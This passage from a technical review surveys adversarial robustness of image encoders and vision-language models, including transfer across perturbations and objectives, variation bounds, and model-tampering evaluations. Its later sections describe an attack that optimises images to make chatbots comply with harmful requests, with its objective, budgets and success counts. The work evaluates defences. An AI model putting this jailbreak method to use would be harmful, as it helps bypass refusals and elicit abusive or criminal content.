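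More recently, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested the encoder FARE in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They gave LLaVA pictures with 15 common kinds of damage, such as fog, blur and compression, at five levels of severity. No attacker optimises these corruptions. They show how a robust encoder handles disturbances that were not included in its training.

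Malik and colleagues compared ordinary CLIP with a FARE encoder trained at 4/255 and with AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder of the same size whose developers used adversarial training on a very large collection of pictures and captions from the web. The figures below show how far the caption score on COCO photographs fell between the mildest and the strongest level of each corruption, as a percentage of the score at the mildest level:

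| Corruption | Original CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14.5% | 84.3% | 60.8% |
| Low contrast | 31.2% | 94.0% | 94.9% |
| Snow | 13.6% | 50.2% | 22.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9% | 55.7% | 31.2% |
| Elastic deformation | 33.6% | 32.6% | 23.7% |
| JPEG compression | 10.7% | 7.7% | 3.0% |

The score fell further with FARE than with the original encoder for 13 of the 15 corruptions. FARE did slightly better than the original on elastic deformation and clearly better on JPEG compression. The result for noise is the most surprising, because noise changes each pixel independently and so closely resembles the perturbations in FARE's training. At the strongest level, though, the noise is far larger than 4/255.

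FARE's training plausibly explains both the fog and compression results, because it teaches the encoder to ignore small differences between pixels. Compression mostly removes fine detail, which the encoder already ignores, but thick fog reduces the differences that outline whole objects until the encoder ignores them too. Malik and colleagues did not test this explanation.

These drops are measured from the mildest level, so they leave out any damage done at that level, and a smaller drop does not imply a better caption. LLaVA's caption score on clean photographs was 121.3 with the original encoder and 108.7 with FARE. If mild compression left both scores unchanged, the strongest compression would reduce them to about 108 and 100, and the original would still be ahead. For fog, the difference between the two drops is too large for the starting scores to change the comparison. The pattern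 was the same but smaller on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about pictures. Fog lowered accuracy by 21.0% with FARE and 7.8% with the original encoder, while compression lowered it by 1.9% with FARE and 10.4% with the original.

The results for AdvXLCLIP-L only partly support the pessimistic reading. It was about as stable as ordinary CLIP under noise, so FARE's weakness to noise probably comes from its short fine-tuning on ImageNet rather than from adversarial training in general. But low contrast ruined the captions with both robust encoders.

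### The same perturbations with a different goal

Warped and foggy pictures are outside the perturbation set chosen for FARE. A jailbreaker who alters pixels slightly may stay inside that set and change only the attack objective, so experiments with such attacks give more direct evidence about misuse.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed an early defence for ImageNet classifiers that is often cited as a warning, though the case is less clear-cut than it looks. Logits are the scores that a classifier gives each class before converting them into probabilities. The method penalises any difference between the logits of a clean picture and those of its attacked version. The paper reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks that could change each pixel by up to 16/255 of its range, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

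Within months, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) showed that targeted attacks reduced the released network's accuracy to 0.6% and untargeted attacks reduced it to 0.1%. The targeted attacks made the network predict the attacker's chosen class 98.6% of the time. Kannan and colleagues replied that their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released.

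Part of the criticism concerned the objective used in training. Instead of maximising the loss on the correct label y, as ordinary adversarial training does, the logit-pairing implementation looked for a perturbation that made a chosen wrong label more likely:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \qquad \text{was replaced by} \qquad \min_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y_{\text{adv}})$$

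A network that resists being pushed from "terrier" to "teapot" can still be easy to push from "terrier" to "spaniel". Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that robustness to targeted attacks is therefore a weaker property than robustness to untargeted ones. If no perturbation can make the output wrong, none can make it wrong in a chosen way. More generally, a defence against a broad goal also covers any narrower goal within it, but the reverse does not follow. This also helps to explain why FARE-4 blocked every attack that sought an exact message but did much less well against attackers who only wanted worse captions.

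However, logit pairing does not show what happens when only the objective changes, because the defence also failed on its own objective. The original evaluation used 20 attack steps. Engstrom and colleagues found that 100 steps lowered accuracy significantly, and they ran their own attacks for up to 1,000. Plots of the loss around individual pictures suggested that the shorter attack had failed because the surface was bumpier than an undefended network's and gradient steps took longer to cross it.

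Training against an attack does not guarantee resistance even to that attack. In a recent example, Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to LLaVA but kept its ordinary CLIP encoder fixed, so only the projection and the language model could adapt to vectors that the attack could move almost anywhere. The average caption score on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8. Under a 100-step attack at the training budget of 4/255, the score was 3.3, lower than LLaVA's 9.6 without adversarial training.

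### Segmentation and depth

A cleaner test keeps the network and the perturbation set fixed and changes only what the attacker optimises. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, using DINO, an image encoder that learns from pictures without labels. They made it robust with DeACL. Like FARE, DeACL uses no labels and pulls the embedding of a perturbed picture towards that of the clean one, but it measures the angle between the two embeddings instead of the distance.

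They then trained a single linear layer on top of the encoder for each of three tasks. Classification names the object in the picture, segmentation assigns every pixel to a class, and depth estimation predicts how far away each point is. One attack, EmbedAttack, did not use the task and pushed the embedding as far as possible from its original position. The task attacks used gradients from the task's own loss. Both kinds had a budget of 8/255.

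The table gives their results for the robust encoder, with the ordinary encoder under task attack for comparison. The segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 1. The depth figures are errors, so lower is better.

| Task and dataset | Robust, no attack | Robust, embedding attack | Robust, task attack | Ordinary, task attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 73% | 2% | 0% |
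| Classification, STL-10 | 97% | 83% | 23% | 0% |
| Segmentation, Cityscapes | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Segmentation, PASCAL VOC | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Depth, NYU-Depth v2 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.79 |

The task attacks broke this encoder almost completely, even though it looked fairly robust to the embedding attack. If the embedding attack found the largest possible displacement, the task attacks cannot have moved the embedding further, so they must have moved it in more damaging directions. But 20 steps may have been too few for the embedding attack to find that maximum. Either way, resistance to the embedding attack was a poor guide to resistance to the task attacks.

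This is the best evidence here for the sceptical view, but it is seriously limited. Kowalczuk and colleagues trained the encoder at 4/255 and attacked it at 8/255, so the task attacks differed from training in budget as well as objective. By their description, DeACL also prepares its training examples against the original encoder, so unlike in standard adversarial training, the encoder never trains on attacks designed to exploit its current weaknesses.

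FARE's training also constrains only embeddings, yet FARE-4 kept about half its accuracy under attacks on classification, so such a complete failure is not inevitable. It may also matter whether the training and test images come from the same source. The DeACL paper reported robustness to task attacks when the model was trained and tested on CIFAR-10. Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the only clear gain they found under task attack was on STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet.

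Encoders with no adversarial training do badly at segmentation under attack, whether their training was self-supervised or supervised. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), attacks lowered the PASCAL VOC scores of seven self-supervised encoders and one supervised encoder by 73% to 83%.

### Training for several goals

If a defence covers only the objective used in training, the obvious remedy is to train on more objectives. Mao, Gupta and colleagues reported in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) that networks trained on several tasks at once became harder to attack on each task. They suggested that training on too few tasks partly explains why deep networks are vulnerable.

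Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, qualified this claim. They found that adding extra tasks indiscriminately, or adjusting how much each task counts, gave "a false sense of robustness", although carefully chosen tasks did help. A later method, *GAT* (2023), combined adversarial training with selected extra tasks. On a chest X-ray dataset, it raised the area under the ROC curve during attacks from 50%, which is equivalent to guessing, to 83%.

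Sharing one representation between tasks also has a drawback. According to *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (2023), attacks on one task damage the others more as the tasks share more of the network. On a dataset of indoor scenes, greater sharing made attacks on segmentation transfer to the other tasks 23 times as strongly, and attacks on depth estimation nearly twice as strongly. This is bad for the defender in the short run, but it implies that the tasks have common weaknesses, and that a defence that repaired the shared part of the network could protect all of them.

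Training examples made for different attack objectives also seem to teach a network different things. In *Confound from All Sides, Distill with Resilience* (2025), Dong, Liu and colleagues compared untargeted and targeted examples for training a small CLIP model to imitate a large robust one. They trained on ImageNet pictures, then measured accuracy under attacks at 2/255 on ImageNet and on three datasets not used in training.

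| Examples used in training | ImageNet | Average of three unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 29.1% | 16.9% |
| Targeted | 25.9% | 20.6% |
| Mixed | 36.6% | 24.7% |

Dong and colleagues' explanation is that an untargeted attack finds the easiest way to get a picture misclassified, and the network learns to defend that weak point on familiar data. Targeted attacks push pictures towards many different classes, so the network learns more of the boundaries between classes. Their own method, which looks for examples that cause errors and differ from one another, did best in both settings.

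Some of the method's advantage probably comes from using more examples. It made ten for each picture, and when it made only one, its average accuracy under attack across 15 datasets fell from 35.7% to 32.2%. The comparison still shows that the objective used to make training examples affects how far the protection extends, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training makes a network resist only the examples it was trained on. But every test counted misclassifications, so the comparison varied the datasets and not the attacker's goal. It does not show that targeted training examples would protect a chatbot against targeted misuse.

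### How much transfer remains

Someone who thinks robustness transfers can accept nearly all of these results and still reject the conclusion. Few of the results show complete failure, and the clearest cases of harm involve very different disturbances, such as pixel changes and warping. Two attacks that have different goals but use the same small pixel changes have much more in common. Their altered pictures come from the same set, so training that makes the encoder more stable on that set can help whatever the attacker's goal is. TeCoA's success in the targeted-caption test is an example.

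Kang and colleagues found useful transfer even among perturbation types. Compared with L∞ training, L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks and higher accuracy against every other type. Geometry explains part of this. Their pictures had 150,528 colour values, so changing every value by 12 out of 255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 4,660. An L2 budget of 4,800, the largest in this comparison, therefore allows every L∞ change of up to 12/255, as well as larger changes concentrated in a few places. A network that resisted every change within that budget would also resist these L∞ changes. Transfer should be good when the perturbations used in training include most of those available to the attacker, and the elastic results are not evidence against this.

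Malik and colleagues also provide evidence that robustness transfers from classification to captioning, although they conclude that robustness learned from pictures alone "does not transfer to multimodal reasoning". They built a version of LLaVA around one of their encoders, a ViT-B/16 vision transformer that had received adversarial training only as an ImageNet classifier. Under a basic attack at 4/255, the average caption score fell from 54.3 to 36.6 with this encoder, and from 100.3 to 9.6 with ordinary CLIP. The robust encoder made LLaVA much worse at describing clean pictures, but LLaVA kept two-thirds of its score under attack, compared with a tenth when it used ordinary CLIP. Under their strongest attack, at 8/255, the scores were 7.3 and 1.1, so most of the protection had disappeared.

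Their best model's robustness transferred further. They took LLaVA with the AdvXLCLIP-L encoder and adversarially trained its projection and language model at 4/255. This also improved results at 8/255, by 3.1 points in COCO caption score and 5.2 percentage points in VQAv2 accuracy. The model held up about equally well against two attack algorithms not used in its training. But when Malik and colleagues repeated the targeted-caption test on a FARE encoder at 8/255, twice its training budget, the attacks largely succeeded.

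Some theory also supports partial transfer. *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* considers tasks that share a representation and differ only in a final linear step. It derives limits on the additional error under attack when a network trained on several such tasks is applied to a new one. The encoder tests on segmentation and depth nominally fit this description because each used one linear layer, but the theory assumes training on several tasks, and DeACL trained its encoder on none. A chatbot fits poorly because an entire language model processes the encoder's vectors to produce the answer.

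Partial transfer may not be enough to prevent misuse. Caption scores and accuracy are averages over pictures the tester chose, so keeping two-thirds of a score counts as an improvement. But a jailbreaker chooses the pictures, can try many of them, and may need only one harmful answer.

The relation between broad and narrow goals also helps the company less than it might hope. If a chatbot would refuse a request shown with the clean picture, a defence that prevented every change in its answer would also prevent harmful compliance. FARE falls well short of that. Blocking six exact messages is also easier than blocking a jailbreaker, because a jailbreaker would accept many different answers to the same harmful request.

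## The view that transfer can be predicted by measurement

TeCoA's training on labels stopped attackers who wanted exact sentences, while the DeACL encoder withstood attacks on its embeddings fairly well but failed at segmentation. If protection carries over in some cases and not in others, the company with the robust encoder needs a measurement, rather than a general rule, to predict before a new attack whether its encoder will be protected. Accuracy under the training attack, the obvious candidate, may not be enough, because two models can have the same accuracy there and differ greatly elsewhere.

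### Variation

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, proposed measuring how far a model's features move. They call the perturbations used in training the source threat model, S, and those available to the eventual attacker the target threat model, T. For each input x, S(x) and T(x) are the sets of allowed versions of x, and both include x itself. The risk of a model f under a threat model N is its average worst loss:

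$$L_N(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell(f(x'), y)\right]$$

If S contains everything in T, the risk under T cannot exceed the risk under S. Dai and colleagues are interested in the opposite case, where T contains all of S and more. They split the model into a feature extractor h and a classifier g that works on the features, and define variation as

$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{a,\, b \,\in\, N(x)} \|h(a) - h(b)\|_2\right]$$

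Variation is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of the same input, averaged over inputs. FARE's loss limits variation indirectly, because two embeddings that both lie within a distance r of the same point are at most 2r apart. FARE-4's average squared distance of 81.9 under attack implies a variation of at most about 18 at 4/255, provided the attack found the largest displacements.

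Suppose the classifier's output changes by at most σ for each unit of change in the features, and the loss by at most ρ for each unit of change in the output. Then

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\, V(h, T)$$

In the proof, the source attacker may leave x unchanged, so the source loss is at least the loss on the clean input. The gap for x is therefore at most the difference in loss between the clean input and the worst version in T(x). Both belong to T(x), so their features differ by at most the largest feature distance within that set. The classifier multiplies this distance by at most σ and the loss function by at most ρ, so the losses differ by at most ρσ times the distance. Averaging over inputs gives the bound.

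A defender who does not know T cannot measure V(h, T), so Dai and colleagues add an expansion function, s, which converts source variation into a limit on target variation: V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor the developer might train. If the features are linear and T differs from S only in having twice the budget, every displacement doubles and s(v) = 2v. They prove that a linear s also exists when S and T use different norms, provided the features are linear and there is a limit on how unevenly they stretch different directions. No such function exists if S contains only the clean input, because source variation is then zero for every model, including models that are unstable under T.

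A small example shows what variation adds to a robustness score. Two models each have one feature, the correct class's margin over the wrong one, so an answer is right when the feature is above zero. The loss is 1 minus the feature, or zero if the feature is above 1, which makes ρ and σ both 1. The source attack moves model A's feature by up to 0.5 in either direction and model B's by up to 3. The target attack has twice the budget and moves each feature twice as far.

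| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature on the clean input | 1.5 | 4 |
| Range under the source attack | 1 to 2 | 1 to 7 |
| Source variation | 1 | 6 |
| Worst loss under the source attack | 0 | 0 |
| Range under the target attack | 0.5 to 2.5 | −2 to 10 |
| Worst loss under the target attack | 0.5 | 3 |
| Bound on that loss | 2 | 12 |

The target attack breaks only B, although the models have equal accuracy and equal loss under the source attack and B looks safer on clean inputs because its lead is larger. Source variation, which the developer can compute without knowing the target, ranks the models correctly. But the bound is four times too high for both. A loss above 1 means a wrong answer, so a bound of 2 would not guarantee that A's answer stays right. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds "can be quite loose" and may predict the loss under unforeseen attacks poorly.

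### Training for low variation

The bound suggests a training method, since a developer can push source variation down and hope that target variation follows. Dai and colleagues add a penalty with strength λ to ordinary adversarial training:

$$\min_{f = g \circ h}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x_i)} \ell(f(x'), y_i) + \lambda \max_{a,\, b \,\in\, S(x_i)} \|h(a) - h(b)\|_2\right]$$

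Gradient steps estimate the second maximum by adjusting two perturbed copies of the image at once to drive their features apart. In most experiments, h is the entire network, so the features are the logits.

The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The spatial attack shifts pixels slightly. In the fourth column, a picture counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both the spatial attack and the training attack. The last column adds recolouring and larger pixel budgets.

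| Training attack and penalty | No attack | Training attack | With spatial attack | With all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, no penalty | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| L∞, penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| L2, no penalty | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| L2, penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

The penalty hardly changed accuracy under the training attack but raised it considerably under attacks not used in training, much as in the example. The L∞ network lost ten points of clean accuracy, and even the improved networks misclassified almost nine pictures in ten when the attacker could choose among all the attacks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the penalty raised an L∞ network's worst-case accuracy only from 2.4% to 3.5%. When Dai and colleagues combined the penalty with perceptual adversarial training, which limits how different a perturbed picture looks as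 measured by another network, the gain was 23 points at one training budget and one point at a larger one.

It is still unknown whether an expansion function exists for deep networks. For each of two training attacks, Dai and colleagues measured source and target variation in 315 snapshots of adversarially trained networks. In every case, a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the target variation. This is encouraging, but many snapshots came from the same training runs, and they compared only L∞ and L2 attacks. They did not plot the spatial attack, for which a relationship is much less obvious.

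### Harmful text and unlimited pictures

The theorem uses the same loss for both attackers. A jailbreaker who stays within the pixel budget used in training would count as foreseen, because the set of allowed images has not grown. But the theorem's assurance covers only the classification loss.

Part of the argument still holds when the attacker's goal changes. With the constant K from the stability argument, average harmful compliance under attack can exceed the baseline harm rate by at most K V(h, T). Accuracy under the classification attack, which is the figure the company advertises, does not enter into this bound. Nobody knows K, and the bound is uninformative once K V(h, T) reaches 1. But if the company is choosing between two encoders that fit the same finished chatbot, K is the same for both, and with equal baselines the encoder with lower variation has the smaller bound. The company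 would have to measure variation on the patch tokens, which LLaVA uses, and a smaller bound does not guarantee less actual harm.

If a jailbreaker can submit any picture, T(x) contains every possible image. Variation is then the distance between the two images that the encoder places furthest apart, which is large because a useful encoder has to keep some images far apart. Dai and colleagues expect the permitted gap to be large, perhaps infinite, for unbounded perturbations. The bound is therefore almost uninformative about a user who draws the picture from scratch, though it is of some use when a third party doctors a photograph.

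### Mismatched budgets

Transfer is easiest to predict when the attacker changes only the size of the perturbation. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a separate ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at each of several L∞ budgets and attacked every network at every budget. They also built TCN, a single network that takes the budget as an extra input.

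| Training budget | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| All (TCN) | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |

Hou and Liu emphasise that each network does best at its own budget, which is nearly true, but the asymmetry in the table is more useful to a defender. A network trained at 8/255 and attacked at 1/255 is 6.5 points less accurate than the matched network, whereas one trained at 1/255 and attacked at 8/255 is 22.6 points less accurate. This is expected in theory, since the larger set of perturbations contains the smaller one. Accuracy also declines smoothly along each row, so a developer who measures it at a few budgets can estimate it at the ones between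 them.

TCN encodes the budget as a vector of sines and cosines, and a small added network uses this vector to compute how much to scale and shift each channel of the features. It has 4.6% more parameters than an ordinary ResNet-18. The budget varies between batches or pictures during training, so the shared part of the network has to work for every budget. At 5/255, 6/255 and 7/255, which it had not trained on, TCN was about three to four points more accurate than the network trained at 8/255. These budgets all lie between two that it had trained on, so the test does not show what happens beyond 8/255.

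TCN needs the attack budget as an input, and a defender won't know it in advance. With the input set to zero, TCN kept 11.7% accuracy under attack at 8/255. Setting the input permanently to 8/255 is a sensible precaution, and it lowered average accuracy across the five columns only from 74.7% to 73.1%. TCN also doesn't always match networks trained for a single budget. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a larger TCN had 21.8% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the network trained at that budget.

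Hou and Liu found a similar pattern in text, using a news classifier and an attack that replaces words with similar ones. Under the attack's loosest similarity limit, a classifier trained at that limit kept 23.3% accuracy, one trained at a very strict limit kept 7.0%, and TCN kept 19.8%. Budget mismatch thus seems to matter for words as well as pixels, though a news classifier has no refusals for an attack to bypass.

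### Correlations across hundreds of classifiers

Changing the type of perturbation makes prediction harder. The largest study of this, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), covers 706 models and about 60,700 adversarial evaluations. Of these models, 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 against L∞ attacks at 8/255, 239 on CIFAR-10 against L2 attacks, and 56 on ImageNet against L∞ attacks at 4/255. The researchers trained most of the models themselves, varying the architecture and settings, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

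For each group, they fitted a straight line that predicts accuracy under an unseen attack from accuracy under the training attack. When the unseen attack used a larger budget or another pixel norm, R², the share of the differences between models that the line accounts for, was above 0.7 in every group. This is equivalent to a correlation of at least 0.84. Accuracy was easier to predict when the budget changed than when the norm changed.

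For the CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ attacks, robustness to the training attack gave almost no information about robustness to two other attacks (R² was close to zero). These were a spatial attack of the kind Dai and colleagues used and an attack that limited the change by a learned measure of visual similarity. Robustness to recolouring was predictable, even though recolouring has no pixel norm either, probably because mild recolouring resembles a small change to every pixel. In Dai and colleagues' tests, adding a recolouring attack to the L∞ training attack did not lower accuracy on CIFAR-10.

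A model's accuracy under the attack used in training can be a misleading guide to its accuracy under unseen attacks. The leading CIFAR-10 network had 70.7% accuracy under the training attack but averaged 35.8% across the six unseen ones. An older network, trained with hypersphere embedding, had only 53.8% accuracy under the training attack but averaged 46.2% across the unseen ones. Li and colleagues did not examine such outliers individually, so the unseen attacks may simply have worked badly on the older network.

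A ResNet-18 trained with variation regularisation had 48.9% accuracy under the training attack, almost the same as the 49.4% of an ordinary adversarially trained network. It averaged 24.8% across the four unseen attacks without a pixel norm, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary network, but was slightly worse under the two with a pixel norm, at 43.3% compared with 45.5%. A developer who knew only the accuracy under the training attack would have had no reason to prefer either network, so variation appears to carry extra information, though one pair of networks is weak evidence.

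Li and colleagues extended their lines to a hypothetical model with perfect accuracy under its training attack. The predicted average across unseen attacks was 52% for the L∞ models on both datasets and 35% for the L2 models. These figures extrapolate far beyond any existing network and assume that training methods do not change. Still, they make it implausible that better scores on the usual benchmark will by themselves produce general robustness. All six unseen attacks also aimed at wrong labels, so the correlations cover changes in the attacker's method, not in its goal.

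### Choosing an encoder with a linear map

A developer building a chatbot has to predict transfer from classification to answering questions about pictures. Training a full vision-language model around every candidate encoder would be expensive, so Malik and colleagues devised a cheaper test. They take a robust encoder φ_r and fit a linear map W that turns its vectors into approximations of those from CLIP's image encoder φ_c, by minimising

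$$1 - \cos\left(\phi_c(x),\, W\phi_r(x)\right)$$

averaged over pictures. (The algorithm in the appendix uses squared distance instead.) Only W learns, and the robust encoder stays fixed. If the fit is good, a developer can compare Wφ_r(x) with CLIP's caption vectors and classify pictures from datasets on which nobody trained the encoder. The test then attacks the combination of encoder and map with ten gradient steps at 1/255, aiming to lower the similarity between a picture and its correct caption. The accuracy that remains is the encoder's score.

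The score depends on how much of CLIP's information the encoder keeps and how stable its vectors are under attack. A linear map can rearrange the information in the vectors but can't add any, so an encoder that discarded much of what CLIP represents will classify badly even without an attack. The map also can't repair instability, because it passes on any movement the attack causes in the directions it uses. LLaVA's projection does a similar job in the finished chatbot, which gives some reason to expect the two results to agree.

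Malik and colleagues scored six robust encoders. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, which were adversarially trained on web-scale captioned images and then on ImageNet, scored clearly better than the four trained on ImageNet alone. Malik and colleagues then built a version of LLaVA around each AdvXL encoder and another around one of the other four, ViT-B/16. As expected from the scores, the AdvXL versions wrote much better captions under attack and answered more questions correctly.

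That is one correct prediction about three encoders. The AdvXL encoders are much larger than the ViT-B/16 and saw far more data, so a ranking by size would have predicted the same order. The published scores omit FARE and the two encoders that eventually performed best, AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H. A harder test would be to publish scores for a dozen encoders of similar size first, then check whether the order held in the finished chatbots. The score also counts wrong labels, so even a good record of predicting results on captions would not establish that it predicts harmful compliance.

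### Attacks on activations and weights

For language models, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) study a different kind of forecast in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They attack a model's internal activations or weights, which ordinary users cannot change directly, and check whether the results predict how well later attacks through the input will succeed. The tampering is meant to be a harsher test than the model would face in normal use.

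Most of their experiments concern unlearning, which trains a model to lose specific knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions from each, and added one published model, for a total of 65. They tested these models against five attacks on the input and six that tamper with the model. Two of the six perturb activations, one removes some of the weights, and three retrain the model briefly, including one that uses only harmless text. They measured an attack's success by how much it raised the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test.

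Three underlying dimensions accounted for 89% of the variation in the success of the 11 attacks, so testing a model against a few well-chosen attacks reveals a good deal about its resistance to the rest. The better of two kinds of retraining on biology texts did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute supplied another attack, which most of the researchers could not see, and retraining matched or beat it on 60 models.

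Retraining therefore gives a cautious but often very high estimate of what an input attack might recover. With the method that scored best overall, the model answered 26% of the questions correctly before any attack, about what guessing would give. The best input attack raised this to 28% and the best tampering attack to 66%. For another method, the figures were 24%, 38% and 71%. Input attacks recovered far more from the second model, yet the two look almost equally weak in the tampering results. Those results show what an attacker could recover if the developer releases the weights, but if the weights stay private, they mainly show that the model still has the knowledge.

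Milder tampering correlates more closely with input attacks. Che and colleagues found positive correlations for perturbed activations, removed weights and retraining on harmless text. Input attacks correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97, and were enough to predict the average success of an unseen input attack. Tampering helped only in predicting the worst case, where the correlation between prediction and outcome rose from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors. Even this gain calls for some caution, because the best combination of input attacks was compared with the best combination from a larger pool that included them, so adding tampering attacks could not have made the result worse. The 65 models are also far from independent, since groups of eight come from the same training run.

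The forecast is weaker for jailbreaks. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine versions of the same Llama model, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Retraining again outdid the best input attack on those eight, but they found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of input attacks. Nine models are too few to settle whether the two are correlated, because unrelated quantities will show a correlation stronger than 0.67, positive or negative, in about one in twenty samples of that size. Tampering did correlate with the success of Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation. Cascade was also strong enough that tampering no longer gave a safe upper estimate of an input attack's success.

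Che and colleagues also ran a test that changed the task as well as the attack, using the UK AI Security Institute's own evaluation of biology capabilities. Scores on this evaluation correlated at 0.64 with scores on the multiple-choice test. After the researchers removed the part explained by this relationship, success at tampering predicted little of what remained, except when the tampering consisted of removing weights or retraining on harmless text. Most of the predictions weakened even between two tests of biological knowledge, which have much more in common than a classification score and a rate of harmful compliance.

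## Robust image encoders against images made to elicit harmful text

Several groups have tested robust encoders against misuse attacks. They took encoders whose adversarial training used only ordinary photographs, labels and captions, built chatbots around them, and showed the chatbots images optimised to elicit abuse or help with crimes. The training included no jailbreaks, so any protection must have transferred from another objective. Some protection clearly did transfer, even at perturbation budgets many times larger than those used in training. The amount is harder to establish because the largest set of published results has no baseline and contains labelling errors.

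### The attack and its objective

Most of these tests use the attack of Qi and colleagues. They took 66 derogatory sentences y₁, …, y₆₆ about a gender, a race and humanity in general, and searched for the image that made a model most likely to write them:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\hat{x} \in B} \; \sum_{i=1}^{66} -\log p(y_i \mid \hat{x})$$

Here B is the set of allowed images, and p(yᵢ | x̂) is the probability that the model assigns to sentence yᵢ given only the image. The attacker searches for the image using 5,000 steps of projected gradient descent, with eight of the sentences in each step, and then gives the model the finished image together with a harmful request.

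An untargeted attack on a classifier lowers the probability of the correct label, whereas this attack raises the probability of 66 particular sentences. Those sentences are a proxy for the attacker's goal, which is to make the model comply with requests that aren't in the optimisation objective. Qi and colleagues took the idea from prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a language model to a new task by optimising its input on a few examples without changing its weights. On their account, the 66 sentences serve as examples of a model that no longer refuses, and the image makes the model behave that way in general.

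The budgets are larger too. The attacks on photographs described so far mostly allow changes of 2/255 to 8/255, which a viewer will hardly notice. Qi and colleagues allowed changes of 16/255, 32/255 or 64/255 to a photograph of a panda, or started from noise and allowed any pixel values.

An attacker who wants wrong labels usually computes a new perturbation for every picture, whereas this attack uses one image with every request. Someone with access to the model's weights can therefore make the image once and give it to people without that access. For any single request, the image is probably less effective than one optimised for that request would be.

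Qi and colleagues also tested how widely the effect spread, using 1,225 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of passages that language models tend to continue offensively. They scored the continuations with Detoxify, an automatic classifier of toxic language. MiniGPT-4 wrote something toxic for 29.1% of the openings when given the unaltered panda image, 46.4% with changes to the image limited to 16/255, and 61.4% with a limit of 64/255. Removing the limit did not increase the rate further.

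### Forty requests, with and without the attack

Schlarmann and colleagues ran this attack on LLaVA-1.5 with the original CLIP encoder, TeCoA-4 and FARE-4. They made a separate image for each encoder and budget, using gradients from the model under attack, and paired each image with 40 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues. The table shows how many requests each version of LLaVA answered, with the increase over its own baseline in brackets.

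| Budget | Original CLIP | TeCoA-4 | FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 (+12) | 14 (0) | 15 (+2) |
| 32/255 | 28 (+16) | 14 (0) | 16 (+3) |
| 64/255 | 36 (+24) | 23 (+9) | 23 (+10) |

As expected, the robust encoders did not improve the baseline, which depends much more on the choice of language model. Qi and colleagues measured baselines on RealToxicityPrompts, using Perspective as the toxicity classifier. The baseline was 34.8% for MiniGPT-4, which uses Vicuna, and 9.2% for a version of LLaVA that uses Llama-2-Chat, which had more extensive safety training.

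At 64/255, FARE prevented more than half of the answers that the attack added to the baseline. The attack added 24 answers with the original model and 10 with FARE. The total number of answers fell by only about a third, from 36 to 23, because it includes those the models gave without the attack. At the two smaller budgets, FARE prevented most of the added answers.

TeCoA did as well as FARE, although its training used only ImageNet labels. This is hard to reconcile with the strict view that a defence covers only the attack objective it was trained against. The protection also extended to perturbations of 32/255, eight times the training budget, where neither the training loss nor any theorem guarantees robustness.

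Forty requests is a small sample. If they were random draws, 36 answers would be compatible with a true rate between about 77% and 96%, and 23 answers with a rate between about 42% and 71%. The difference between the original and the robust encoders at 64/255 is probably real, but the differences between TeCoA and FARE could easily be due to chance. These ranges don't account for variation between images, because each result depends on a single image.

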